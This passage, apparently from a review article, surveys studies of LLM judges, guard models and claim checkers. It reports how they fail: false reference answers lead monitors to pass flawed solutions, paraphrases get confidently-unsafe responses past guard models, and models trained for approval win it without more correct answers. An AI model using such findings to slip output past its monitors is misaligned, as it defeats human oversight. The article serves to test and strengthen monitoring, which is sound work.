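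Independent work with different models also supports it. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) created 416 faulty records by inserting single errors into records of AI agents working with simulated patient files. Six open models then judged the faulty and correct versions separately. The score was the share of faulty records flagged minus the share of matching correct ones flagged, so random guessing would score 0.

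The six judges scored between −0.04 and 0.04 when they saw only the task and the agent's final answer, and between 0.67 and 0.81 when they saw the full record of the agent's steps and the data it had received. The effect of model size was the same as in RAGTruth. With the full record, Qwen3 improved from 0.67 at 8 billion parameters to 0.81 at 32 billion, and gpt-oss from 0.69 at 20 billion to 0.77 at 120 billion. Without the record, the larger versions did no better than chance. Rewriting the judges' instructions while keeping the evidence the same changed the average score by at most 0.10.

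About three-quarters of the inserted errors didn't change the final answer, so the judges were bound to fail on those. But they did no better on the errors that did change it, presumably because a wrong lab value looks as plausible as a right one.

### Some monitors can't use the evidence

Evidence helps a monitor only if the monitor can interpret it. Mohammadi showed two judges every step the support agent had taken and told them to check each one. The 14-billion-parameter judge flagged all 200 faults that had left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 sound cases. The 8-billion-parameter judge, from a different model family, flagged almost every fault but also all 100 sound cases.

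A larger model isn't always more accurate, however. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave several judges the same evidence for 300 real-world claims, mixed with passages about other claims. Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters gave the right verdict on 186 claims, the 27-billion version on 156, and Gemma 4, with 31 billion, on 157.

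The larger Qwen model scored lower than the smaller one mainly because it answered "not enough information" more often, on 151 claims compared with 93. When it gave a definite verdict, it was right 81% of the time, compared with 75% for the smaller model. The larger model might therefore suit a monitor that sends undecided cases to a person. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning in every model, which may have lowered the larger models' scores. Running the small model five times with the passages in different orders and taking the majority verdict raised its total to 196.

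When the researchers removed the relevant passages and left only the unrelated ones, the judges they tested gave a definite verdict on just 7% to 14% of claims. This is reassuring if searches for evidence sometimes fail, but it required judges that could answer "not enough information".

### What to show the monitor

Kumar and colleagues also varied which material the judge saw. For most of these results, they used a small language model to decide whether a judge's complaint matched an error that annotators had marked. No person checked the model's decisions, and the choice of matching method can matter a great deal. On one RAGTruth sample, the share of errors found was 65% without the source and 91% with it when the model did the matching. With a stricter method, which looked for overlap with quoted text, the shares were 95% and 92%.

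The stricter method may have overstated the blind judge's performance, because the judge quoted so much text that its quotes were bound to overlap with many errors. A different language model later agreed with at least 92% of the original matching decisions on RAGTruth. This makes the first set of figures more credible, although both models could have made the same mistakes.

With that caveat, the judge needed surprisingly little of the source. On 166 RAGTruth answers, Kumar and colleagues gave it only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text. Its recall was 0.908, or 98% of the 0.927 it reached with the whole source. Recall overstates this result, because the judge still reached 0.870 when given everything except those sentences. A more informative measure is false alarms per error-free answer, which rose only from 3.36 to 3.73 with only the closest sentences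 but nearly tripled without them.

So the closest sentences mainly stopped the judge from flagging claims that the source supported. Numbering the source sentences and requiring the judge to cite one for each complaint cut false alarms further, to 2.88 with the full source, and lowered recall by only half a point. Placing the right source among ten irrelevant documents lowered recall by about 5 points.

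Replacing the source with one from a different question did far more harm. In a larger RAGTruth sample, the judge raised 7.5 false alarms per error-free answer with the right source, 12.4 with no source and 20.9 with the wrong one. Recall was 0.923 with the right source and 0.607 with none. It was higher with the wrong source than with none, at 0.761, because a judge that flags more text catches more errors by accident.

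A correct reference can also mislead a judge. FRANK is a set of machine-written news summaries in which people labelled each sentence, and it includes a human-written summary of every article. Here is how the same judge did with different material:

| Shown with the summary | Faulty sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
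| The article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| The human summary | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| The article and the human summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

Showing the judge the article made it useful by stopping it from flagging most of the correct sentences. Adding the human summary undid 82% of the improvement in precision, the share of flags that are right. This is probably because a good summary leaves out most of the article, and the judge seems to have treated sentences that were true to the article but missing from the summary as unsupported. Two repeat runs gave nearly the same result, but it comes from one dataset and one judge.

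The reference had the opposite effect on HaluEval's questions, each of which has one correct answer. There the judge scored 0.919 with the reference answer alone and 0.852 with the source alone. A reference is therefore safer when it is the only acceptable answer than when it is one of many. (Reasoning problems are a separate matter, because a correct final answer doesn't show that the steps are sound.)

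Incomplete evidence can be worse than none, even for strong judges. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked judges to check answers that cited internet standards, some of which newer standards had replaced. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new documents. In some runs they also saw a record of which documents were still in force, from which the researchers had deleted half the replacements. These are the outdated citations that each judge caught, out of 24 that the damaged record wrongly listed as current:

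| Judge | With the documents only | With the documents and the damaged record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The judges still had the information they needed to catch these citations, but they mostly relied on the record instead. When the record was labelled as an unverified note, or came with a warning that it was incomplete, every judge except Gemma caught most of the citations it had been missing. These changes also brought back false alarms about documents that a newer document had updated but not replaced. Developers who supply a record should therefore tell the monitor how complete it is.

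### A small model with the source

If the evidence matters more than the monitor's strength, a much simpler program might be enough. Kumar and colleagues built one around DeBERTa, a small language model trained to decide whether one text entails another. Their program, which doesn't generate text, compares an answer's claims with sentences from the source, records which sentences support or contradict each claim, and flags claims that the source contradicts or doesn't support.

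On 390 RAGTruth answers, this program had a recall of 0.927, against 0.915 for Gemini 2.5 Flash with the same sources. It also raised fewer false alarms per error-free answer, 5.6 against 7.5. The way the program combined the comparisons was essential, because the entailment model had a recall of only 0.64 when used on its own to compare pairs of texts.

The program was nearly useless on summaries that paraphrase their source. On 200 pairs from HaluEval, it flagged 96% of the hallucinated summaries but also 92% of the correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.522. It treated rewording as a lack of support. In this setting, then, a content check failed half of the two-way test. A developer could use a program like this when answers stay close to their sources, but would need a stronger model for answers that paraphrase more freely.

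### When a system acts on a blind monitor's reports

Some systems pass a judge's complaints back to the model that wrote the output and have it try again, so a blind judge's mistakes end up in the text. Kumar and colleagues tested this on three datasets, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. The main one was IFEval, whose requests contain requirements that a program can check, such as length or format. Two open models had written 1,080 responses, which had to meet 1,664 requirements in total. After one revision, the program checked every requirement again.

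For comparison, the researchers also told the models to revise without any feedback, or gave them an accurate report from the checking program:

| | IFEval: requirements satisfied | HaluEval: answers correct | GSM8K arithmetic: solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Blind judge's report | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Informed judge's report | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Told only to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
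| Accurate report from the checker | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On IFEval, the blind judge's reports led the models to fix 90 requirements and break 331. Models that were told only to revise fixed 98 and broke 56. The judge had wrongly called more than half of the 331 faulty, and the rest broke as a side effect of other edits. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites similar findings from six kinds of task, in which AI agents damaged correct work after being told it was faulty. In a smaller run with new reports each round, the share of satisfied requirements fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

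The IFEval result overstates the danger for most real systems, because the blind judge saw only the response, not the user's request. In a more realistic follow-up on 300 responses, the judge saw the request with the specific requirements removed, as if a developer had put them in separate instructions. Revising based on the judge's reports still lowered the share of satisfied requirements by 8 points, while revising without feedback raised it by 6.

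The evidence from the other datasets is weaker. On HaluEval, the blind judge saw the question but not the source, a common arrangement in practice. Accuracy fell by 4 points, but it fell almost as much when the model was told only to revise. On arithmetic, revising without feedback did the most damage, perhaps because a model that must change something without new information will often change a correct answer.

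An informed judge wasn't always enough either. Gemini's informed reports barely helped on HaluEval and slightly lowered accuracy on arithmetic. When Kumar and colleagues switched the judge to Claude Haiku 4.5, informed reports improved results by 7 points on IFEval, 16 on HaluEval and 6 on arithmetic. Haiku's blind reports worsened results on all three, although the drop on arithmetic may be due to chance.

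## Does a monitor with the right answer check the reasoning?

Giving a monitor the right answer helps it notice wrong conclusions. In the most direct test so far, there was no sign that it helped monitors find faulty reasoning behind correct ones. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, so a marker who looks only at the answer will miss the mistake. This marker seems to be checking substance because neat handwriting doesn't sway them, but they haven't read the student's reasoning.

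Developers have given judges reference answers for years. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) includes a grading prompt with instructions to begin by comparing the response with a reference answer. Reference answers suit problems with a single correct answer better than news summaries, where they can mislead the judge, as *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* showed.

### 237 physics solutions

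In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) used 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved every question in numbered steps, which gave 237 solutions. The researchers planted no errors, so any in the solutions were the models' own.

Each solution got two labels, one for whether its final answer was right and one for the first step, if any, that contained a false statement. A false statement counted even if the solution later corrected it or never used it. Omitting a justification or dropping an approach didn't count.

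Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions. Separately, two language models debated the labels for all 237. The lead author then settled the disagreements without seeing whether the physicists or the models had proposed each label. The physicists and models agreed on whether the final answer was right for 95.6% of the solutions they both covered, and on whether there was an error for 79.3%. When both named a faulty step, they named the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% for random picks.

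In the end, 130 solutions were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer but contained a false step. Eight monitors then had to say whether each solution contained an error, and where the first one was. The main conditions differed only in what the monitor knew about the answer:

| Condition | What the monitor saw besides the question and the solution |
|---|---|
| Blind | Nothing |
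| Hint | The right answer, described as unverified |
| Certified | The right answer, described as known to be correct |
| Revised | Its own blind verdict, followed by the certified answer |

The certified prompt also warned that a solution can reach the right answer and still contain a false step.

### The gain came from wrong answers

The monitors had a mean balanced accuracy of 0.637 when blind, 0.712 with the hint and 0.796 with the certified answer. Between the blind and certified conditions, recall rose from 62% to 84% and specificity from 66% to 76%. On these figures alone, the monitors seem to have become much better at checking physics.

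But consider a rule that flags a solution whenever its final answer differs from the certified one. It catches the 83 solutions with wrong answers, misses the 24 hidden errors and passes all 130 sound solutions, so its balanced accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{83}{107} + \frac{130}{130}\right) = 0.888.$$

This rule reads none of the reasoning, and it still beats the average monitor that had the certified answer.

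The monitors' own gains followed the same pattern. On solutions with wrong answers, seeing the certified answer raised the monitors' mean recall by 29.9 points, to about 95%, and nearly eliminated the differences in recall between them. Qwen3 32B, which was close to chance without the answer, caught 96% of these solutions, and Fable 5, a much stronger Anthropic model, caught 99%.

On the 24 solutions with right answers and hidden errors, mean recall was about 52% without the certified answer and about 44% with it. The drop could be due to chance, but there is no evidence of a gain. Across all the solutions with right answers, sound or flawed, balanced accuracy was 0.586 without the certified answer and 0.597 with it. Monitors given the certified answer were more willing to pass any solution that reached it, which helped with the sound solutions and hurt with the flawed ones.

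It is reasonable for a monitor to treat a solution as less likely to contain an error when the answer is known to be right. In this collection, 45% of all solutions contained an error, but only 16% of those with right answers did. Using this information makes a monitor more accurate, but its score then reflects the information it was given about the answer as well as its ability to follow the argument.

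### Changing the answer but not the reasoning

Solutions with wrong answers may differ from the others in ways that make their errors easier to spot. To rule this out, Yeadon and colleagues ran another experiment with seven of the monitors. They kept each solution the same and changed the answer labeled correct in the prompt.

For 82 solutions with wrong answers, the researchers certified each solution's own wrong answer as correct. The share that the monitors flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than with the true answer and 38.9 points lower than with no answer, so a false answer that matched the conclusion was much worse than none. For 50 sound solutions, the researchers certified a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question, and the share flagged rose by 58.0 points.

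| Monitor | Balanced accuracy when blind | Faulty solutions flagged: matching false answer vs. no answer | Sound solutions flagged: conflicting false answer vs. true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.525 | −18 points | +21 points |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.528 | −23 | +46 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.540 | −24 | +72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.595 | −59 | +66 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.632 | −27 | +72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.644 | not tested | not tested |
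| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.795 | −57 | +63 |
| Fable 5 | 0.844 | −64 | +66 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash changed least because it flagged nearly everything anyway. When blind, it caught 97% of the faulty solutions but passed only 8% of the sound ones.

False answers misled even the strongest monitors. Fable 5 flagged 83% of the faulty solutions when blind, but 19% when the prompt labeled their wrong answers correct. Every weaker monitor flagged more than 19% when blind.

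The false answers also led monitors to pass solutions whose errors they had correctly identified. In 177 cases, a monitor had found the exact faulty step when blind. The monitors passed only 2 of these when given the true answer, but 98 (55%) when given the matching false answer. Conflicting answers had the opposite effect, leading monitors to newly flag sound solutions in 199 cases. In 165 of these, the monitor blamed a reasoning step that the labels marked as correct, rather than the conclusion.

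Real benchmarks can also contain false reference answers. The researchers closely examined 99 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and judged the official answer to be wrong or physically unsound in 16 of them. They used corrected answers in their own tests. A model that makes the same mistake as the answer key would put a monitor in much the same position as the false certificates did.

In this study, using a stronger monitor often helped more than giving a monitor the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.795 without the certified answer, about the same as the average monitor with it, and couldn't have reached that score by comparing conclusions.

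### How serious were the hidden errors?

The study's main weakness is that only 24 solutions had a right answer and a hidden error. The lead author had to settle the labels for 16 of them. The labellers also knew the right answers, which may have led them to overlook subtle errors in solutions that ended correctly.

Most of the 24 errors didn't matter much either. Eight were in abandoned lines of thought or were later corrected, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation slips that didn't change the result. Only two solutions had no valid argument for their answer. One was for a question partly about whether a resonance frequency goes up or down when a player puts a mute on a violin's bridge. The model correctly answered "down", but its reason was that an amplitude decreases. The frequency actually goes down because the mute adds mass.

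The instructions were to flag any false step, though someone who only wants the answer might be happy for a monitor to pass the other 22. Two serious cases are too few to show whether monitors do better when the error matters. The experiment with false answers is stronger evidence because it doesn't use the 24 solutions and relies mainly on whether final answers were right, which the labellers rarely disputed.

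### Naming the faulty step

A monitor can flag a faulty solution for the wrong reason, so the researchers also counted how often it named the first false step. The average was 26% without the certified answer, 38% with it, and 42% when the monitor gave a verdict before seeing it.

Part of this modest improvement came from flagging more solutions, which gives a monitor more chances to hit the right step by luck, but some improvement remained after the researchers corrected for that. On 19 errors where the physicists, the debating models and the final label all agreed on the step, accuracy rose from 38% to 63%. Knowing that a conclusion is wrong apparently helps a monitor search for the cause. But the monitors also more often picked a step that came after the true error, in 35% of faulty solutions instead of 21%, possibly because they were working backwards from the conclusion.

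Judges can also accept a gap in an argument because they fill it in themselves. In an example from *LogicGraph* (2026), a solution drew a conclusion from two facts but left out the rule connecting them. A formal verifier rejected the step, but the LLM judges accepted it. The step would probably have passed under the physics labels too, since missing justifications didn't count as errors there. Anyone who wants a monitor to check reasoning therefore has to decide whether a plausible but incomplete argument should pass.

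### Judges that ignore the reference

Models also deferred to false answers in an earlier study by an overlapping team, *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026). Five models marked answers to 1,151 school and textbook physics questions. The average of their marks differed from the human mark by 12.7% of the available marks when the models had no solution, 8.3% with the official solution and 31.6% with a false one. The researchers made the false solutions by, for example, flipping a sign or multiplying a number by ten.

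Even with false solutions, the models' ranking of the answers stayed fairly close to the human ranking, with a correlation of 0.77 compared with 0.85 when they marked blind. They had also been told to mark strictly by comparison with the solution, so they deferred to it partly because they were following instructions.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, found the opposite problem. They gave 13 judges factual questions with false reference answers, and counted a verdict as right if it followed the reference. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, the reference gave Bing Russell, an unrelated name, instead of Shere Khan. The response to be graded also gave Bing Russell, but a judge rejected it and explained that the correct answer was Shere Khan.

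Some of the false references were random answers of the same type, such as another person's name. Others were plausible mistakes. The effect was largest on SciQ, a set of science questions:

| Judge | Drop in accuracy with random false references | Drop with plausible ones |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60 points | 13 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 58 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | 49 | 22 |
| Qwen3 30B, with step-by-step reasoning | 14 | 4 |
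| GPT-5 | 2 | 1 |

"Accuracy" here means that the judge follows the reference. A monitor meant to catch false claims should reject the answer "Bing Russell", so many of these failures would be successes in ordinary use. They are a problem when the reference is right and the judge's knowledge is out of date.

The judges' beliefs explain much of the pattern. When the researchers replaced a reference with the judge's own mistaken answer, the drop in accuracy almost disappeared. The drop was also small for facts that change quickly, since a model is less likely to have firm beliefs about them. With random references on SciQ, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped by 49 points. Telling it to rely only on the reference reduced the drop to 34 points. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66 points, because it used the reasoning to argue against the reference.

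### Judges that solve the problem first

If no reference is available, a judge can solve the problem itself and compare the response with its own solution. The verdict then depends heavily on whether the judge can solve the problem.

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested this mainly on business and finance questions. The judge had to pick the correct response from a pair, and the researchers measured its agreement with human labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. These are the results for GPT-4o, a model from 2024:

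| Reference | Questions GPT-4o could answer | Questions it got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Its own answer | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Written by a person | 0.86 | 0.80 |

The fall from 0.28 to 0.14 is within the margin of error, but a correct reference clearly helped on questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer. References that GPT-4o wrote and people checked worked about as well as human-written ones. Checking matters, because Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 model-written references for the mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench were wrong or inconsistent.

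Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, found the same dependence in 11 judges. They measured how strongly a judge's success at answering a question correlated with its success at judging someone else's answer, controlling for whether that answer was correct. With ordinary step-by-step judging, the correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset. Using the judge's own answer as a reference raised the correlation by about 0.35 on average. On MMLU Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, this method improved verdicts only for judges that could answer more than half of the questions correctly. The researchers don't expect the same threshold to hold elsewhere.

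A reference answer that the judge writes itself has the same weakness as a certified answer, since it encourages the judge to compare conclusions. The judge may also make the same mistake as the model it monitors, and the wrong conclusion would then match the judge's own, much as in the experiment with false certificates. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges accepted their own incorrect answers more often than those of other models, especially when the reference was their own answer or there was no reference.

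### Why defer in one study and disobey in another?

The choice of models can't fully explain the different results, because the physics experiment and the study of swapped references both tested Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. The two models followed false answers in physics but often ignored them on factual questions. None of these studies varied all the relevant conditions together, so any explanation of the difference is conjecture.

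The plausibility of the false reference probably matters most. In physics, the false answers came from capable models or from small changes to the right solution. On factual questions, judges ignored random references far more often than plausible ones. Krumdick and colleagues found a similar difference. On questions GPT-4o could answer, the judges' agreement with people was 0.46 with no reference, 0.50 with an unrelated one and 0.21 with one a person had subtly edited to be wrong. The judges sometimes noticed that the edited reference was wrong and overruled it.

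Judges may also defer less to a reference when they have a firm belief about the answer. A judge may have one about who Mowgli's enemy is, but few will have one about the answer to a very hard physics question. This doesn't easily explain the marking study by Yeadon and colleagues, though, where models deferred on school questions that they could mark fairly well without help.

The prompt's wording also seems to contribute. In the physics study, balanced accuracy was higher when the prompt described the answer as correct than when it described the same answer as unverified. On factual questions, GPT-4o adhered more closely to the reference when instructed to follow it.

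If plausibility is the main factor, judges will be better at ignoring absurd references than believable ones. That would be a problem because mistakes in real answer keys are usually believable. A convincing but false legal authority might mislead a monitor in the same way.

### How to test a monitor

A test should run the monitor on the same solutions with and without giving it the correct answer. It should report recall separately for solutions with wrong answers and for those with right answers but faulty reasoning. The test set needs more solutions of the second kind than the two serious cases in the physics study.

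Swapping the answer is a cheap addition, because it needs no new solutions or labels for individual steps. If the verdict on an unchanged solution flips when only the supplied answer changes, the monitor is relying on that answer. *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (2026) measures something similar in judges of recorded speech, which it calls the reference-follow rate:

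$$RF = \Pr[\text{judge repeats the supplied label} \mid \text{the supplied label is wrong}].$$

A rate of 0 means the judge never repeats a wrong label, and 1 means it always does. The same test puts the wrong label in four places in the prompt, in case its position affects the verdict.

The monitor should also have to identify where the error is. This is difficult to test because experts have to label the steps, and they often disagree. In a pilot for the physics study, six annotators agreed on the exact step only 43% of the time and were within one step of each other 64% of the time. In the main study, giving monitors credit for a neighbouring step raised the score expected from random guessing by more than it raised the monitors' scores, so a score that gives this credit needs to be compared with chance.

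When there are no numbered steps, a test can check the monitor's stated reason instead. *Solver to System* (2026) does this for models that decide whether scientific simulation code is valid. An LLM judge records whether the model named a real defect and whether it made false claims about the code. A human expert's review of 20 of these cases supported the judge's ability to tell correct explanations from incomplete or partly wrong ones.

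The score without the answer better predicts how a monitor will do on unsolved problems. Even that score may overstate how well a monitor will do if it has to step in before a solution is finished. When Yeadon and colleagues showed their monitors one step at a time and hid the rest, mean balanced accuracy fell from 0.637 to 0.614, and the share of errors that the monitors located exactly fell from 26% to 20%.

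## Do verdicts hold when outputs are reworded or written to pass?

Verdicts often don't hold when outputs are reworded or written to pass. Some guard models have reversed confident verdicts after a harmless paraphrase, and models trained to get a judge's approval have become better at getting it without answering more questions correctly. Content checks hold up better, as long as they actually compare the output with sound evidence.

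A monitor faces three pressures. A model can phrase the same answer in many ways without trying to pass. Training that rewards passing makes whatever the monitor tends to accept more common, even if nobody intended that. And a writer who knows about the monitor can adapt to it on purpose. Random rewording hits a monitor's weak spots only by luck, so a monitor that copes with it may still fail under training or deliberate adaptation.

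### Paraphrases of the same answer

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested a large and a small version of three guard models. Each guard scores a response from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with 0.5 as the dividing line. The researchers had a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, rephrase each response in several ways and discard any version that it judged to have a different meaning. They measured the *label flip rate*, the share of responses for which at least one paraphrase got the opposite label.

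| Guard model | Confidently unsafe (0 to 0.25) | In between | Confidently safe (0.75 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50% | 83% | 0.3% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75% | 77% | 0.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60% | 24% | 0.1% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 36% | 49% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 39% | 50% | 0.6% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53% | 51% | 0.5% |

Flips in the middle band are unsurprising, since a small change in score can move it across the threshold. The first column is more worrying because between 36% and 75% of the responses that a guard had confidently classified as unsafe had at least one paraphrase that passed. Almost no confidently safe responses flipped, so rewording mostly caused missed detections rather than false alarms.

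These rates are higher than the chance that any single rewording changes the verdict, because a response counts as flipped if even one paraphrase in its set flips. If each of ten paraphrases had an independent 7% chance of flipping, the rate would be $1 - 0.93^{10}$, or 52%. Round figures like 50%, 60% and 75% suggest that few responses fell in the unsafe band.

Some of the flips may have been right because the rewording changed the meaning. The researchers tried their filter on a standard set of sentence pairs, and human raters had judged only 64% of the pairs it accepted to be very similar. One supposed paraphrase turned "Don't let anyone in" into "Prevent any unauthorized access", and Llama Guard's score rose from 0.21 to 0.90. The second instruction is milder, so a guard that judges meaning could reasonably score it higher. Other cases are harder to justify. One guard gave 0.98 to "I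 am sorry, I cannot answer that" and 0.41 to "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", although both are polite refusals.

To make the guards steadier, Pinneri and Louizos chose one target score for each set of paraphrases and trained the guard to give every version that score:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - \hat{p}|$$

Here $p_i$ is the guard's score for version $i$, $\hat{p}$ is the target and $n$ is the number of versions. The method needs no human labels, but the choice of target matters a lot. Using the average score as the target made flips rare, but partly by raising all the scores, which moved the guards toward passing everything. Accuracy on a separate set of human-labelled responses fell slightly.

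The researchers' own target avoids this because it depends on how the scores are spread. If a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, so a lucky wording can't raise the scores of the whole set. If a few score much less safe, it is the 75th, and if the spread is even, it is the 40th. With this target, the average flip rate over the six guards fell from 36% to 15% (counting the three bands equally), and accuracy rose a little in five of them. A low flip rate still didn't guarantee accurate verdicts, since the small ShieldGemma had the lowest, 6.5%, but was only 49% accurate, about the same as chance.

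The guards were also tested on styles they hadn't been trained on, such as legalese and pirate talk. After training, confidently unsafe verdicts flipped less often in all six guards, and the rate fell from 85% to 27% in the small Llama Guard. But confidently safe verdicts flipped more often in three of them, so the training only partly carried over to new styles.

Pinneri and Louizos also recommend temperature scaling, which rescales a guard's confidence without retraining the guard. In ShieldGemma, this cut flips in the middle band from 50% to 3%. However, temperature scaling never moves a score across 0.5, so it can change which band a response counts in but not its label.

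Newer guards may be steadier. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) reports that English paraphrases changed the verdicts of guards for AI agents no more than the guards' own noise did. Recall fell only for one guard under one kind of rewording, by 1.3 percentage points. Changes in false alarm rates ranged from a 4.8-point fall to a 3.0-point rise. That test used different guards and a different task, so it doesn't show which made the difference. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) is less reassuring about rewording users' requests, since it found monitors weakest where the model was most willing to comply.

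### News stories in the wrong style

Guard models are supposed to judge meaning, but many older fake-news detectors relied on style because their training data paired sober prose with real news and sensational prose with fake news. In *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, Wu, Guo and Hooi (2024) tested 13 detectors, none of which consulted outside sources. They had a language model rewrite the test articles so that real stories read like tabloid pieces and fake ones like mainstream reports.

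All 13 detectors did worse on all three datasets, with F1 falling by 3 to 38 points. The largest fall was in Llama 2 13B, a general language model that had not been trained on any of these datasets, so its reliance on style presumably came from its original training text.

The remedy was similar to the one for guard models. Wu and colleagues built a detector called SheepDog from RoBERTa, a small language model. For each training article, they added one sober and one sensational rewrite and penalised the detector for giving the rewrites a different verdict from the original. SheepDog also learned to predict why a larger model thought an article was fake, for example because it lacked credible sources. These are the F1 scores:

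| Dataset | RoBERTa, original articles | RoBERTa, restyled | SheepDog, original articles | SheepDog, restyled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact (politics) | 87.4 | 76.2 | 88.4 | 81.0 |
| GossipCop (celebrities) | 74.1 | 71.0 | 75.8 | 74.5 |
| LUN (satire, hoaxes and propaganda) | 82.1 | 52.5 | 93.0 | 85.6 |

Nearly all of SheepDog's improvement came from the rewrites. Without them, its score on the restyled LUN articles dropped to 53.3, while leaving out the reasons lowered it by less than a point. Scores probably improved most on LUN because its fake articles have such strong styles and its test articles come from publishers that don't appear in the training data. A detector that had learned the habits of particular publishers couldn't use them to judge those articles.

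GPT-3.5 wrote both the training rewrites and the test articles, so SheepDog may have learned that model's way of restyling. When Llama 2 wrote the training rewrites instead, the scores fell by less than 4 points, so the overlap can't explain much of the gain.

A bigger limitation is that SheepDog, though trained not to rely on style, still has no evidence to check claims against. It can learn which kinds of story tended to be false in its training data, but a new falsehood of an ordinary kind wouldn't stand out.

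### Checkers that overlook the numbers

Content checks have a matching weakness, as they may not notice when a claim has changed. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026) tested this with real-world claims containing numbers, each paired with evidence that settles it. One true claim was that US unemployment fell to 3.5% in February 2020. When the researchers changed the figure to "six percent" and left the evidence alone, an untuned model still called the claim true, although the evidence gave the figure as 3.5 percent.

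They used six kinds of edit. Some wrote a number in words, put "about" in front of it or turned it into a range, and each of these came in a version that kept the claim true and a version that made it false. The other three substituted a random number, inverted the number or hid it behind "#" signs, and always counted as making the claim false. The table shows how often each model gave the right verdict on claims that were originally true:

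| Model | Original claims | Edited but still true | Edited to be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 78% | 80% | 74% |
| Qwen3 8B, untuned | 86% | 85% | 63% |
| Qwen3 8B, trained on ordinary claims | 96% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen3 8B, trained on ordinary and edited claims | 93% | 91% | 98% |

Ordinary training raised the checker's score on the original claims to 96%, but the checker then accepted almost any altered version of them. It caught no more than 13% of the false versions for any kind of edit. Aarnes and Setty attribute this to training data that never included a plausible claim whose number disagreed with the evidence. The checker could do well by recognising what true claims generally look like, much as earlier classifiers had used "did not" to spot the false claims in FEVER.

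Adversarial fine-tuning, which adds edited claims to the training data, raised the checker's accuracy on false edited claims to 96–100% for every kind of edit. The checker still accepted 91% of the edited claims that remained true, so it wasn't simply rejecting every altered claim. It improved most, by 7.5 points, when the false number was within 10% of the true one, and by only 2.9 points when the number was off by more than 100%. A model that had only learned to spot clumsy edits would probably show the opposite pattern.

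GPT-5.4 Pro's 74% was pulled down by claims with hidden numbers, of which it caught only 17%, and claims with inverted numbers, of which it caught 39%. It caught around 90% of the rest. It is debatable whether a claim with its number hidden is false, since it hardly claims anything. The 22% of true original claims that GPT-5.4 Pro rejected may be more troubling for a monitor.

The improvement was also narrow. When Aarnes and Setty left hidden numbers out of the training data, the checker caught only 13% of them. They then tested it on VitaminC, a dataset where the claim stays the same and the evidence changes. On 5,227 pairs of passages that differed only in a number, the adversarially trained checker got both verdicts right 54% of the time, compared with 84% for the untuned model. It accepted "$24.9 million" as support for a claim that a film had "grossed more than $25 million". It had apparently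 learned to check whether two numbers were close, which caught most of the altered claims but failed when the claim set a minimum. Training on both datasets together fixed this and gave about 98% accuracy on each.

So a content checker can become robust to the changes that its developers thought to include. These tests also gave every checker the right evidence, and a monitor that has to find its own evidence would do worse.

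### Training for human approval

Rewording and editing change the output without involving the monitor. In training, however, the monitor's verdicts shape what the model learns to write. A common training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward model based on people's judgements.

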